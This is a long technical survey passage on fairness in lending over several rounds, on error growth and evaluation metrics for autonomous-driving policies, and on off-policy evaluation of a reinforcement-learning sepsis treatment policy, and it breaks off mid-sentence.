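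Without a constraint, the bank lends only to people with a score of 750, who make up 60% of H and 10% of L. If it has to lend to both groups at the same rate, it could lend less to H or more to L. Raising the common rate from 30% to 60% adds 300 loans in H, which earn 150, and 90 loans to members of L with a score of 550, which lose 135, so the bank chooses 60%. Of its 180 borrowers in L, about 114 repay and 66 default, and the average score in L falls.

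This happens partly because L is small. If L had 340 members in the same proportions, the additional loans would cost the bank more than it gained from H. The bank would then choose 30%, and L's average would rise by 6.75 points. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that equal lending rates harm the disadvantaged group when it is a small enough part of the population, provided that lending to it at the other group's usual rate would lower its average score.

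Liu and colleagues' main tool is the outcome curve, which plots the change in a group's average score against the share of the group that gets loans. Since the bank lends to people with the highest scores first, each additional loan helps less than the one before, so the curve rises to a peak and then falls. L's curve peaks at a lending rate of 30%. Above 34%, L does worse than it would if the bank maximized profit, which they call relative harm. Above 48%, L's average score falls, which they call active harm.

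Equal opportunity reaches the peak in this example, but part of the bank's lost profit comes from refusing 231 people in H who have a score of 750. The last row of the table shows an alternative that Liu and colleagues propose, maximising L's average score directly within a limit on lost profit. Here a loss of 30 units is enough, and neither group does better under any other rule. However, the bank has to know how loans affect scores to use this rule, whereas anyone with the loan records can check whether lending rates are equal. Separate thresholds for the two groups may also be illegal, which is a question of feasibility.

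The fairness rules can't be ranked in general. Liu and colleagues found settings in which equal lending rates do harm and equal opportunity helps, and others in which the reverse is true. Equal opportunity can even give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than maximizing profit would. When they applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers if a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the rules lowered that average. Liu and colleagues add that a bank which underestimates a group's ability to repay lends it too little, so a fairness rule is more likely to help.

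### Many rounds

Let $d_t$ be the disparity between the groups in round $t$, such as the difference in lending rates or in average scores, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest disparity that the decision maker accepts. Short-term group fairness requires $d_t \le \varepsilon$ in the current round, and stepwise fairness requires it in every round. Long-term group fairness requires it only at the end of a planning period, or in the limit as $t$ grows.

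A lending rule that does harm in one round may do good over many rounds, and the reverse can also happen. In a simulation in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), lending without constraints made the advantaged group much better off while the other group stagnated. Equal opportunity improved both groups. Equal lending rates harmed the advantaged group at first, but eventually everyone was better off. The lender also did better under a fair policy. According to the paper, such results depend on the task and the initial conditions.

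Other studies have found less encouraging results for fairness rules that a bank applies separately in each round. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023) cite the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues in *Fairness is not static* (2020) among the work showing that such rules can lead to unequal populations and may even amplify bias.

Rateike and colleagues instead choose the long-run state first and then look for a policy that leads to it. Let $\mu^s$ be the distribution of scores in group $s$, and let $P_\pi^s$ contain the probabilities that a member of the group moves from one score to another in one round under policy $\pi$. A steady state satisfies

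$$\mu^s = \mu^s P_\pi^s,$$

so the distribution stays the same although individuals continue to move. The search covers fixed policies with a fair steady state that the population reaches from any starting point. A standard theorem guarantees this if people can eventually get from any score to any other and their movements do not follow a regular cycle.

The method was tested on the American credit data over 200 rounds, with scores in four bands. The bank's goal was to maximize profit while staying close to equal opportunity. The population converged to the same steady state from all ten random starting distributions. Starting from the real distribution, the policy became as fair as a stepwise policy, which enforced equal opportunity in every round, and earned only slightly less than a policy that ignored fairness. The stepwise policy achieved its fairness by lending to everyone, and its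 results varied widely from round to round.

This comparison favours the long-term policy because Rateike and colleagues computed that policy from the same dynamics they used in the simulation. The stepwise policies were simple statistical models that had to learn from each round's data. The long-term policy needed time to bring the groups' lending rates together, and Rateike and colleagues acknowledge that fairness may suffer in the meantime.

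### The price of fairness

The profit a bank gives up for fairness depends on the fairness rule. For the credit data, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calculates that a bank keeps 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity and 69.8% under equal lending rates. The example with groups H and L exaggerates the cost, since the bank keeps only 54% and 48%, respectively. These figures all cover a single round.

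Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, compare the cost over short and long horizons. They call a policy fair if the groups' average scores differ by at most $\alpha$ after lending, and define the price of fairness as

$$\text{PoF} = \max_I \left(1 - \frac{\text{best profit of a fair policy in case } I}{\text{best profit of any policy in case } I}\right).$$

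It is therefore a worst case over all possible populations, profits and score changes.

In the example, H starts with an average score of 680 and L with 570, a gap of 110 points. Maximizing profit widens the gap to 136. The cheapest way to keep it at 110 is to refuse 500 of the 600 people in H with a score of 750. This cuts profit from 315 to 65, a price of 79%, and L gains nothing. Jabbari and Wang prove that the price over one round can come arbitrarily close to 100% as $\alpha$ approaches zero. This remains true when the groups' initial distributions are almost identical, even if the bank never lends to people whose loans would both lose money and lower their expected scores.

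They find that equitable lending can cost the bank almost nothing over many rounds. Their investment policy also lends to people who lose the bank money at first but whose scores should rise. Scores have a maximum, which eligible members of both groups eventually reach, so the difference between the groups shrinks and the bank earns a good profit on everyone at the maximum. If the bank can afford the initial loss, that loss is small compared with the gains over a long period.

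The proof needs strong assumptions. In the version where scores change after every loan, eligible borrowers must almost never default, and each success must cut the chance of default to a third or less of what it was. With scores from 0 to 100, an initial advantage of 10 points and a moderate choice of the constant in the proof, the chance of default can be at most 1%. At 1%, lending to such a borrower loses money on average only if a default costs the bank more than 99 times the profit on a repaid loan. The theorem is therefore of little use for borrowers like those with a score of 650 in the example, 30% of whom default. The tolerance $\alpha$ must also be large enough to allow for people whom the policy never selects.

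In a second version, the bank observes several loans to each person before it updates the score, which averages out bad luck. Default rates then don't need to be so low, but this version relies on the assumption that the expected score change is a positive whole number at every score. Taken literally, that assumption rules out borrowers whom a loan would be expected to harm.

Jabbari and Wang simulated a million applicants over 100 rounds. They compared the investment policy with one that maximised immediate profit and two that limited the expected difference between the groups in every round, one of them to zero. The investment policy reduced the difference and earned the most in total, even though the repayment probabilities did not meet the assumptions of the first version.

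Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy can also be better for the bank. They give fairness a weight between 0 and 1 and use today's applicants to find the best policy for each weight. Then they let scores change and apply each policy to the population it has produced.

A loan to an applicant at the bank's break-even point brings neither profit nor loss on average. If she repays, her score rises, and the next loan to her is profitable. If she defaults, the bank refuses her next time and loses nothing further. So the bank gains from lending slightly below the break-even point whenever repayment raises scores. How far a default lowers her score does not affect the bank's future gain, but it may matter a great deal to her.

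A Rawlsian measure of fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the rejection rate of the worse-off group. With this measure on the credit data, and with 75 points gained on repayment and 150 lost on default, every fairness weight below about 0.19 gave a policy that some fairer policy matched or beat on both criteria in the second round. With 150 points gained on repayment, the same was true of every weight below about 0.27. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead minimised the difference between the groups' rejection rates, the threshold for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700, and the bank earned most in the second round by giving fairness no weight.

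The comparison leaves out the bank's losses in the first round. These hardly matter when the threshold drops only slightly, because loans just below the break-even point cost the bank very little. But at a weight of 0.19, the threshold for Black applicants falls from about 655 to 580, and the losses on the additional loans could outweigh the later gain. A comparison of whole trajectories would add up the bank's gains and losses across both rounds.

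A bank's gain may also come from harm to borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues ran a version in which scores could only fall, and measured the bank's success by how often it correctly predicted repayment. More lending to risky applicants led to more defaults, and the bank then rejected more people correctly, so its accuracy improved while Black applicants became less likely to repay. The apparent improvement disappeared when they measured success by profit.

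### Fairness at every step

The argument for stepwise fairness is that it protects people who apply before the population has converged. If a bank unfairly refuses someone a mortgage at thirty, treating other applicants equally forty years later does not compensate that person. A bank that promises fairness in the long run can also always postpone it. Stepwise fairness is easier to enforce, at least for lending rates, because a regulator can check this year's loans without a forecast.

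A simulation by Rateike and colleagues illustrates why a policy shouldn't be judged on its early or late rounds alone. They compared the equal-opportunity policy with one that maximised the population's ability to repay without losing money. For about 40 rounds, the second policy had the smaller accumulated disparity in lending to people who would repay, so it would have looked fairer in a review after 20 rounds. After those 40 rounds, it became highly unfair.

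The drawbacks of requiring fairness at every step depend on what the bank has to equalise. Equal lending rates in every round can push loans onto people who are likely to default. Requiring equal average scores can force the bank to hold back the advantaged group, and in Jabbari and Wang's simulation the bank earned less this way than through patient investment. A compromise is to set a loose limit on disparity for every round and a strict one for the end, which allows some temporary disparity but prevents a very large one.

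### What to equalise

Requiring equal lending rates or equal opportunity equalises chances of getting a loan, while a requirement on average scores or repayment ability equalises outcomes. In the example, equal lending rates gave 60% of each group a loan, but the average score rose by 31.5 points in H and fell by 4.5 in L. Equal outcomes do not guarantee equal chances either. Rateike and colleagues point out that groups with the same distribution of scores may still differ in their ability to repay or access to credit.

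A policy can also aim to equalise paths over time. Two people may both have a credit score of 700 after ten years, one with access to credit throughout and the other after nine years of refusals. Their final outcomes are the same, as are their chances of a loan next year, but only the first could borrow to buy a house or start a business in the meantime. A measure of the whole path, such as the number of years with access to credit, would show this difference.

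A gap between groups is a poor measure of how well they are doing, because it can shrink when the better-off group loses. A welfare function avoids this by rewarding gains for everyone while giving more weight to those who have less. For two groups, a simple one is

$$W = \tfrac{2}{3} \times \text{lower average} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \text{higher average}.$$

| Rule | H afterwards | L afterwards | Gap | $W$ |
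|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 711.5 | 575.3 | 136 | 620.7 |
| Equal lending rates | 711.5 | 565.5 | 146 | 614.2 |
| Equal opportunity | 699.4 | 576.8 | **123** | 617.6 |
| Highest average score for L | 711.5 | 576.8 | 135 | **621.7** |

Equal opportunity has the smallest gap, but it ranks below maximum profit on welfare because switching to it from maximum profit gains L only 1.5 points and loses H about 12. The welfare measure gives the worse-off group a weight of two thirds, and the ranking would reverse only if that weight exceeded 0.89. The weight is a value judgement, and someone who cares only about the worse-off group could set it to 1.

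### Before and after chance

In the example, equal opportunity requires the bank to choose 369 of 600 people in H who have identical scores. If it draws lots, each person has the same 61% chance, so the procedure is fair before the draw. Afterwards, 231 people have no loan, although they are as creditworthy as those who received one. If the bank drew lots at the same rate every year, about 34 of the 600 would be refused three years in a row.

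The economist Peter Diamond drew attention to this distinction in 1967. Suppose two people are equally deserving and only one can receive a benefit. The results are just as unequal whether the benefit is given to one outright or decided by a coin toss, but the coin toss seems fairer because both have a chance. A ranking based only on final results cannot reflect that preference.

Two applicants each have a well-being of 600, and the bank can make either one large loan, which adds 90 points for the person who gets it, or two small ones, which add 40 points each. If the bank tosses a coin for the large loan, one applicant ends with 690 and the other with 600, so the welfare function $W$ is 630 whoever wins. With two small loans, both end with 640 and $W$ is 640. The small loans are therefore better when $W$ is applied to well-being after the toss, which corresponds to per-trajectory utility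 (ESR). Utility of the average (SER) corresponds to applying $W$ to expected well-being before the toss. Each applicant can then expect 645, so $W$ is 645 and the coin toss is better.

As with the two towns, the coin toss is easier to defend if good rounds can make up for bad ones. A group's average also doesn't show this kind of luck among its members. Under maximum profit, L's average score rises by 5.25 points, but about 27 people gain 75 points, 3 lose 150 and 270 have no change.

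### When the dynamics are assumed

The main objection to long-run comparisons is that they depend on how loans and refusals are assumed to change people. Liu and colleagues assume that a default costs 150 points and a refusal nothing. For the main simulation by Rateike and colleagues, a default leaves the score unchanged. In their experiments on fairness weights, Valdrighi and colleagues subtract 50 points for a refusal. With repayment always worth 75 points, L's average score in the example changes as follows:

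| Rule | Default −150, refusal 0 | Default 0, refusal 0 | Default −150, refusal −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | +5.3 | +6.8 | −39.8 |
| Equal lending rates | −4.5 | **+28.5** | **−24.5** |
| Equal opportunity | **+6.8** | +17.3 | −28.3 |

The loans are the same in every column, but the ranking of equal lending rates changes from worst to best. The harm that Liu and colleagues found disappears if defaults do no damage, and if refusals do enough damage, equal lending rates become the least harmful rule.

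One reply is that nobody can avoid such assumptions. A bank that tests a policy only on past applicants implicitly assumes that its decisions will not change future applicants. Rateike and colleagues add that some dynamics follow from fixed bureaucratic rules, such as a formula for credit scores, and that analysts can estimate others from records that follow people over time. But fairness research has few such datasets, and expert guesses may simply confirm what the experts already believe. Experimenting on applicants would provide better data, but it would require making some decisions at random.

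Another reply is to use a shorter time horizon. Liu and colleagues limit their model to one round because designers usually know when they will review a system, and because over longer periods changes in the economy may matter more than the bank's decisions. This reduces the uncertainty but leaves out the later rounds, when investment is supposed to bring benefits.

Analysts can also test policies under several dynamics. Rateike and colleagues repeated their calculations for populations in which refused applicants work to improve their scores and for populations in which they become discouraged. The policies met their targets each time, but the researchers computed a new policy for each set of dynamics. A bank that doesn't know which dynamics apply needs a single policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Of the three rules in the table, equal opportunity is the safest choice for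 L because it comes first or second in every column.

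## Safety over a whole drive in automated driving

Turning the steering wheel affects a driver's next decision almost at once because it changes where the car will be, whereas a loan changes a borrower's credit score over months or years. A driving policy can therefore drive badly even if it makes only small errors at each moment.

### How small errors grow

Many driving policies learn by imitation. Engineers record human drivers and train a program to predict the driver's actions from the car's sensor data. The recordings mostly show competent driving near the middle of the lane. If the program lets the car drift half a metre towards the kerb, the car is in a position that few recordings contain. The program's next action is then less reliable, and the drift may grow.

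In 2010, the researchers Ross and Bagnell calculated how much damage this can do. Suppose the program chooses a wrong action with probability $e$ in the situations that human drivers encounter, and a drive lasts $T$ steps. In the worst case, the car never recovers from its first error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of bad steps is

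$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(1-e)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \min(T,\; eT^2).$$

If a policy makes ten decisions a second, each with a 0.01% chance of error, and an error spoils its own step and every later one, the expected number of bad steps is about 0.5 in a 10-second drive and about 48 in a 100-second drive. The drive is ten times as long but has nearly a hundred times as many bad steps. If each error spoiled only its own step, the expected numbers would be 0.01 and 0.1.

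One remedy is to let the program drive during training while an expert gives the right action for each situation. The program then also learns from the situations its own errors lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) uses this idea to obtain an error bound that grows only in proportion to $T$. The bound is useful when a good driver could still correct the error, such as a drift of half a metre, but not when the car has already gone through the guard rail.

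### When the growth is slower

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that growth with $T^2$ can be avoided even without an expert to consult. They accept that the bound is tight if only the error rate per step is known, but they analyze whole trajectories instead.

A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and one of $N$ candidate rules matches the expert exactly. The program picks a rule that agrees with the expert throughout all $n$ recorded drives. A rule that would deviate somewhere in a share $p$ of drives passes this test with probability $(1-p)^n$. With confidence $1-\delta$, every rule that passes therefore has

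$$p \le \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million rules, 10,000 recorded drives and 99% confidence, at most 0.18% of drives contain any deviation, regardless of how long the drives are. If a drive has $T$ steps and contains a deviation with probability $p$, the deviation can spoil at most $T$ steps, so the expected damage is at most $pT$. This limit grows in proportion to the length of the drive, but longer recordings also give more chances to expose a wrong rule.

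The result depends on these conditions. If the program learns a separate rule for each time step, the growth with $T^2$ returns. It can also return if the expert's actions vary at random, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues tested imitators of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari-playing program, and found that the imitators' relative shortfall did not increase with task length.

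Human drivers fit the conditions poorly. Two drivers may respond differently to the same gap in traffic, and either may react to something the cameras missed, so perhaps no candidate rule matches them. Foster and colleagues expect imitation to be unstable in some practical settings and think the assumptions of current theory are too coarse to explain why.

An experiment in Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, suggests that the problem affects cars. They trained a driving program only on real recordings, then tested it with both real and artificial camera images. It scored 62.3 with real images and 61.0 with artificial images showing the view from the recorded position. Its score fell to 44.2 when the artificial images showed the scene four seconds later from positions around the human driver's path. Poor image quality explains little of this drop,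 but the later scenes may also be harder for other reasons.

### Recorded drives and closed-loop simulation

A log-based test compares a policy's plan with what a human driver did in a recording. In a closed-loop simulation, the policy controls a simulated car, so its earlier actions affect the situations it faces later. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues ran both kinds of test on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving.

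In the log-based test, each planner (the part of a driving system that decides where to go) predicted the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. In the simulation, it drove for 15 seconds in each of 1,118 scenarios, while the other vehicles either repeated their recorded movements or reacted to the car. It lost points for collisions, leaving the road, slow progress and discomfort, and the best possible score was 100.

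| Planner | Log-based test | Closed loop, others repeat the recording | Closed loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | **86** | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | **93** | **92** |
| GC-PGP | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | **93** | **92** |
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a simple rule from 2000 that follows the centre of the lane and accelerates unless the car is near its target speed or too close to the vehicle ahead. PDM-Closed simulates 15 variants of this rule, with different speeds and positions in the lane, and chooses the one with the best predicted outcome. PDM-Open came first in the log-based test even though it has no information about other road users. It is a small neural network whose only inputs are the centre line of the route and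 the car's own motion.

Of the six planners other than the hybrid, the three best in the log-based test were the three worst in both simulations. Across these six, the rank correlation between the log-based scores and the scores with reacting traffic is about −0.77. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its score in the log-based test, but it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open planned to follow the human's lane, but in the simulation its errors accumulated until the car left the road.

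PDM-Hybrid shows that the log-based score can double without any change in how the car drives. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. Dauner and colleagues kept those two seconds from PDM-Closed and let a neural network correct the rest, which raised the log-based score from 42 to 84. When the network also corrected the first two seconds, the score with reacting traffic fell from 92 to 58.

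Closed-loop results depend on the simulator, however. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because the reacting vehicles follow a similar rule. This can't fully explain IDM's score, since it was almost the same when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. But the replayed vehicles don't brake for a car in their way, and the reacting ones are unrealistically passive. All planners also had perfect maps and perfect information about their surroundings. The human driver's own path scored only 80 with reacting traffic, partly because the controller sometimes strayed from it, so PDM-Closed's score of 92 doesn't mean it drives better than a person.

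### Measuring the safety of a drive

Let $c_t$ be the harm or violation at step $t$, and $C = \sum_t c_t$ the total for a drive. Common measures of safety are:

- expected cost, $\mathbb{E}[C]$;
- the probability of any violation, $P(C > 0)$;
- conditional value at risk, which is the average of $C$ over the worst drives, such as the worst 1%;
- the smallest margin, $\min_t d_t$, where $d_t$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle at step $t$.

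A risk of 0.1% per step sounds small. Over 1,000 independent steps, the probability of at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

If each step carries an independent 0.1% risk of failure, a drive of 1,000 steps has a 63% risk of at least one failure. At ten steps a second, that drive lasts less than two minutes. To keep the risk for the whole drive at 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.001%.

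Independence is a strong assumption, because a dirty camera causes trouble throughout a drive. Suppose 1% of cars have such a camera and a risk of 10% per step, while all other cars have no risk. The average risk per step is still 0.1%, but the other measures change:

| | Risk spread evenly | Risk only in cars with a dirty camera |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations per drive | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of any violation | 63% | 1% |
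| Average violations in the worst 1% of drives | about 4.4 | 100 |

If a violation is a crash that ends the drive, the probability of any violation is more useful than the expected cost or the worst cases, and risk concentrated in a few drives is far better than risk spread across many. If a violation can happen repeatedly, such as driving too close to cyclists, the worst cases point to a serious fault that is hidden in the expected cost.

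Averages within a drive can also mislead. Suppose one car passes three cyclists at distances of 10, 10 and 1.5 metres, and another passes each of them at 3 metres. The first car has the larger average distance, about 7.2 metres against 3, but it breaks a rule that requires at least 2 metres. Comparing the smallest distances, 1.5 and 3 metres, correctly ranks the second car as safer.

The smallest margin ignores how long a car stays close to an obstacle, and other measures have similar gaps. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) discusses a speed limit of 45 km/h. If a measure records only whether the car exceeded the limit, slowing down afterwards doesn't improve the car's score. The paper suggests counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess.

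### What a limit on risk allows

A car that never moves is safe but useless, so safety has to be combined with progress and comfort. In a weighted sum, enough progress can make up for any collision. Three other methods are meant to prevent this: a constraint on safety, a score in which safety terms multiply the rest, and a ranking of rules. These methods can still select different policies from the same list. In this example, every policy drives comfortably and has no near misses apart from its collisions, and a progress of 1 is the most a car can safely make.

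| Policy | Scenes with a collision | Progress in other scenes | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1% | 0.5 | collisions ranked above progress |
| Moderate | 0.2% | 0.8 | a limit of 0.5% on collisions |
| Fast | 2% | 1.0 | the multiplied score (NAVSIM) |

The usual formal model for a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost and a limit $d$ to the ordinary model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

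No amount of progress can justify exceeding the limit, but a policy may use the entire allowance for a small gain in progress. Because the limit applies to the average, a company could also meet it by choosing at random before each drive, using the fast policy one time in six and the moderate one otherwise. The average collision rate is then exactly 0.5%, and progress rises from 0.80 to about 0.83, but passengers on the fast drives face four times the permitted risk. To rule this out, the company has to apply the limit to each drive's risk or to the worst cases.

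A strict constraint also gives no guidance when no available action satisfies it. If a collision is unavoidable, a constraint against collisions forbids every option equally, although hitting a wall at 10 km/h is much better than hitting it at 50 km/h.

### Scores that multiply safety terms

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark of the same name. A policy receives real camera images and plans four seconds of driving, and a simple simulator carries out the plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements. Because the policy plans only once and nobody reacts to it, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the benchmark as a log-based test with measures taken from simulation. The score for a scene is

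$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}.$$

$NC$ is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 after one with a static object, and 1 otherwise. $DAC$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. The terms inside the brackets are progress ($EP$), time to collision ($TTC$, which is 0 after a near miss and 1 otherwise) and comfort ($C$). The weights seem to have little effect on the top rankings, since the first three places in the 2024 competition stayed the same with equal weights.

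Within a scene, no amount of progress can make up for hitting a pedestrian, but a plan with full progress and a near miss scores 7/12, the same as a plan to stand still safely.

Multiplication protects safety within each trajectory, but the benchmark then averages the scores of all scenes, so a policy can make up for collisions in some scenes with higher scores in others. In the example, the fast policy scores 0.98 × 1, or 0.98, and the moderate one scores 0.998 × 11/12, or about 0.915. The fast policy would still win if it crashed in 8% of scenes.

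*S2Planner* (2026) points out that the formula must not be applied to averages over the dataset. For example, the planner UniAD has average subscores of 97.8 for collisions, 91.9 for staying on the road, 78.8 for progress, 92.9 for time to collision and 100 for comfort. Applying the formula to these averages gives 79.3, which is the utility of the average (SER). The correct score, based on per-trajectory utility (ESR), is 83.4. The correct score is higher because failures tend to occur in the same scenes, and a scene that already scores zero cannot lose more points.

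The 2025 revision adds driving in the right direction ($DDC$), obeying traffic lights ($TLC$), keeping to the lane ($LK$) and a second measure of comfort. As *SparseDriveV2* (2026) and Cao and colleagues give it, apart from small differences in notation, the formula is

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16},$$

where $HC$ and $EC$ measure comfort. Cao and colleagues also waive the penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene, for example by briefly using the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. They admit that this may hide real failures, because human driving is not always safe.

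The revised test has two stages. A policy first plans from the recorded position, then from about 12 artificial positions four seconds later. The second stage gives the most weight to the positions nearest to where the first plan ended, and the test multiplies the scores of the two stages. A policy therefore has to handle positions off the human driver's path.

Averaging still lets a policy make up for worse safety with better scores on other criteria. On the test's public leaderboard in March 2026, SimScale had fewer at-fault collisions than DrivoR and left the road less often in both stages. DrivoR still ranked higher, with a score of 54.5 to SimScale's 53.2. It was more comfortable in both stages and made more progress in the first, although it also kept to the right driving direction more often in the second.

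### Ranked rules

Censi and colleagues compare trajectories using a rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule measures how badly a complete trajectory violates some requirement. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule it violates less. When all the rules are in a single ranking, a lower rule matters only if the trajectories tie on every higher one. Some rules can be left unranked relative to each other, so a regulator can set the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers.

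If an obstacle blocks the lane and the car can't stop in time, the car crosses the double line, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line. Unlike a strict constraint, the rulebook still lets the car choose the least bad option when every option is bad.

In an experiment with a planner for real cars, Censi and colleagues made two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When the planner treated all collisions equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and so reduced the impact speed. When the planner gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster but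 the other driver would be to blame.

Under ranked rules, the slightest improvement on a higher-ranked good outweighs any loss on a lower-ranked one. The cautious policy in the table would win even if it made almost no progress. A threshold can prevent this. If the top rule counts only collisions above 0.5%, the cautious and moderate policies tie on safety, and the moderate one wins on progress. The rule then works like a constraint as long as some policy meets the limit.

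A rulebook ranks single trajectories, so anyone who uses it to compare policies must also choose a safety measure across trajectories, such as the probability of any collision. Its priorities are easy to read, but it may need many rules. The production code at nuTonomy, the company where Censi and colleagues worked, had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They argue that public debate and regulation should settle the priorities for safety and liability.

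### How well the scores predict driving

Cao and colleagues compared their two-stage score with closed-loop simulation for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.83 for a single-stage score, while the distance from the human driver's path barely predicted the simulation results. However, the comparison left out traffic lights, lane keeping and one measure of comfort, because the simulator did not support them. Some of the agreement is also by construction, because the original NAVSIM score reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score and the comparison used nuPlan.

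Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, which collects published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation with 220 routes and reactive traffic. Bench2Drive multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route therefore scores higher than one that safely completes 45% of it.

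The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.90. Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress correlated most strongly with the Bench2Drive result, at 0.83, and collisions least, at 0.45. With eight planners, a correlation of 0.45 could easily arise by chance. The collision scores were also all between 97.8 and 99.5, and such a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect. These differences still matter for safety, because the worst planner lost more than four times as many points to collisions as the best.

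The planner SafeDrive had the best collision score but fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, for which Bench2Drive deducts points. Their data cast doubt on this explanation, because they used a version of the Bench2Drive score that records slow driving separately, and SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the planners that moved ahead of it on Bench2Drive. Chance may have contributed, since the same program's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points between runs, and SafeDrive was seven points behind fourth place.

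The original NAVSIM score also leaves little room for improvement. In *Driving on Registers* (2026), the best version of DrivoR scores 94.6, close to the human drivers' 94.8. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends that researchers support any claim about driving with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop simulation in which traffic reacts. This would still only compare one kind of test with another, and Cao and colleagues say they have not shown a correlation with driving on real roads.

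## Judging a sepsis treatment policy from past patients

Engineers can test a driving policy in a simulator and count the collisions, but no simulator of a critically ill patient is nearly as good, and trying an untested treatment policy on real patients could kill some of them. Analysts therefore estimate the policy's value from the records of past patients whose doctors made their own treatment decisions. This is called off-policy evaluation because the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. The best-known example concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

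Besides treating the infection, doctors support circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach as aiming for a mean blood pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluids until they stop helping, and then adding vasopressors if necessary. Experts increasingly doubt that one target suits everyone, and they disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors. Septic shock is the severe form of sepsis in which fluids alone can't maintain blood pressure, and more than 40% of patients with it die in hospital.

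### A treatment table with 750 rows

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to find a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors. Their data came from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston. For each patient they took 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and summarised them in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours. A clustering algorithm grouped similar summaries into 750 states. An action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. The only reward comes at the end of the trajectory, and is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

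The researchers used 80% of the admissions to count how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. These frequencies became the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process, and a standard algorithm then found the best action in each state. The resulting policy, the AI Clinician, is a table that recommends one pair of doses for each of 750 states.

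They repeated the procedure with 500 different clusterings and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower bound on its 95% confidence interval. Then they evaluated it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, with survival to the end of the hospital stay as the outcome. The median estimate of its value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. If later rewards count fully, a value of $v$ corresponds to a survival rate of $(100+v)/200$, so these figures would mean about 92% and 78%. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

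### Weighting past patients

The estimates come from importance sampling, which gives each past patient more or less weight according to how well the treatment agrees with the new policy. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the new policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ the probability that the doctors take it. The weight of patient $i$ is the product of the ratios along the trajectory,

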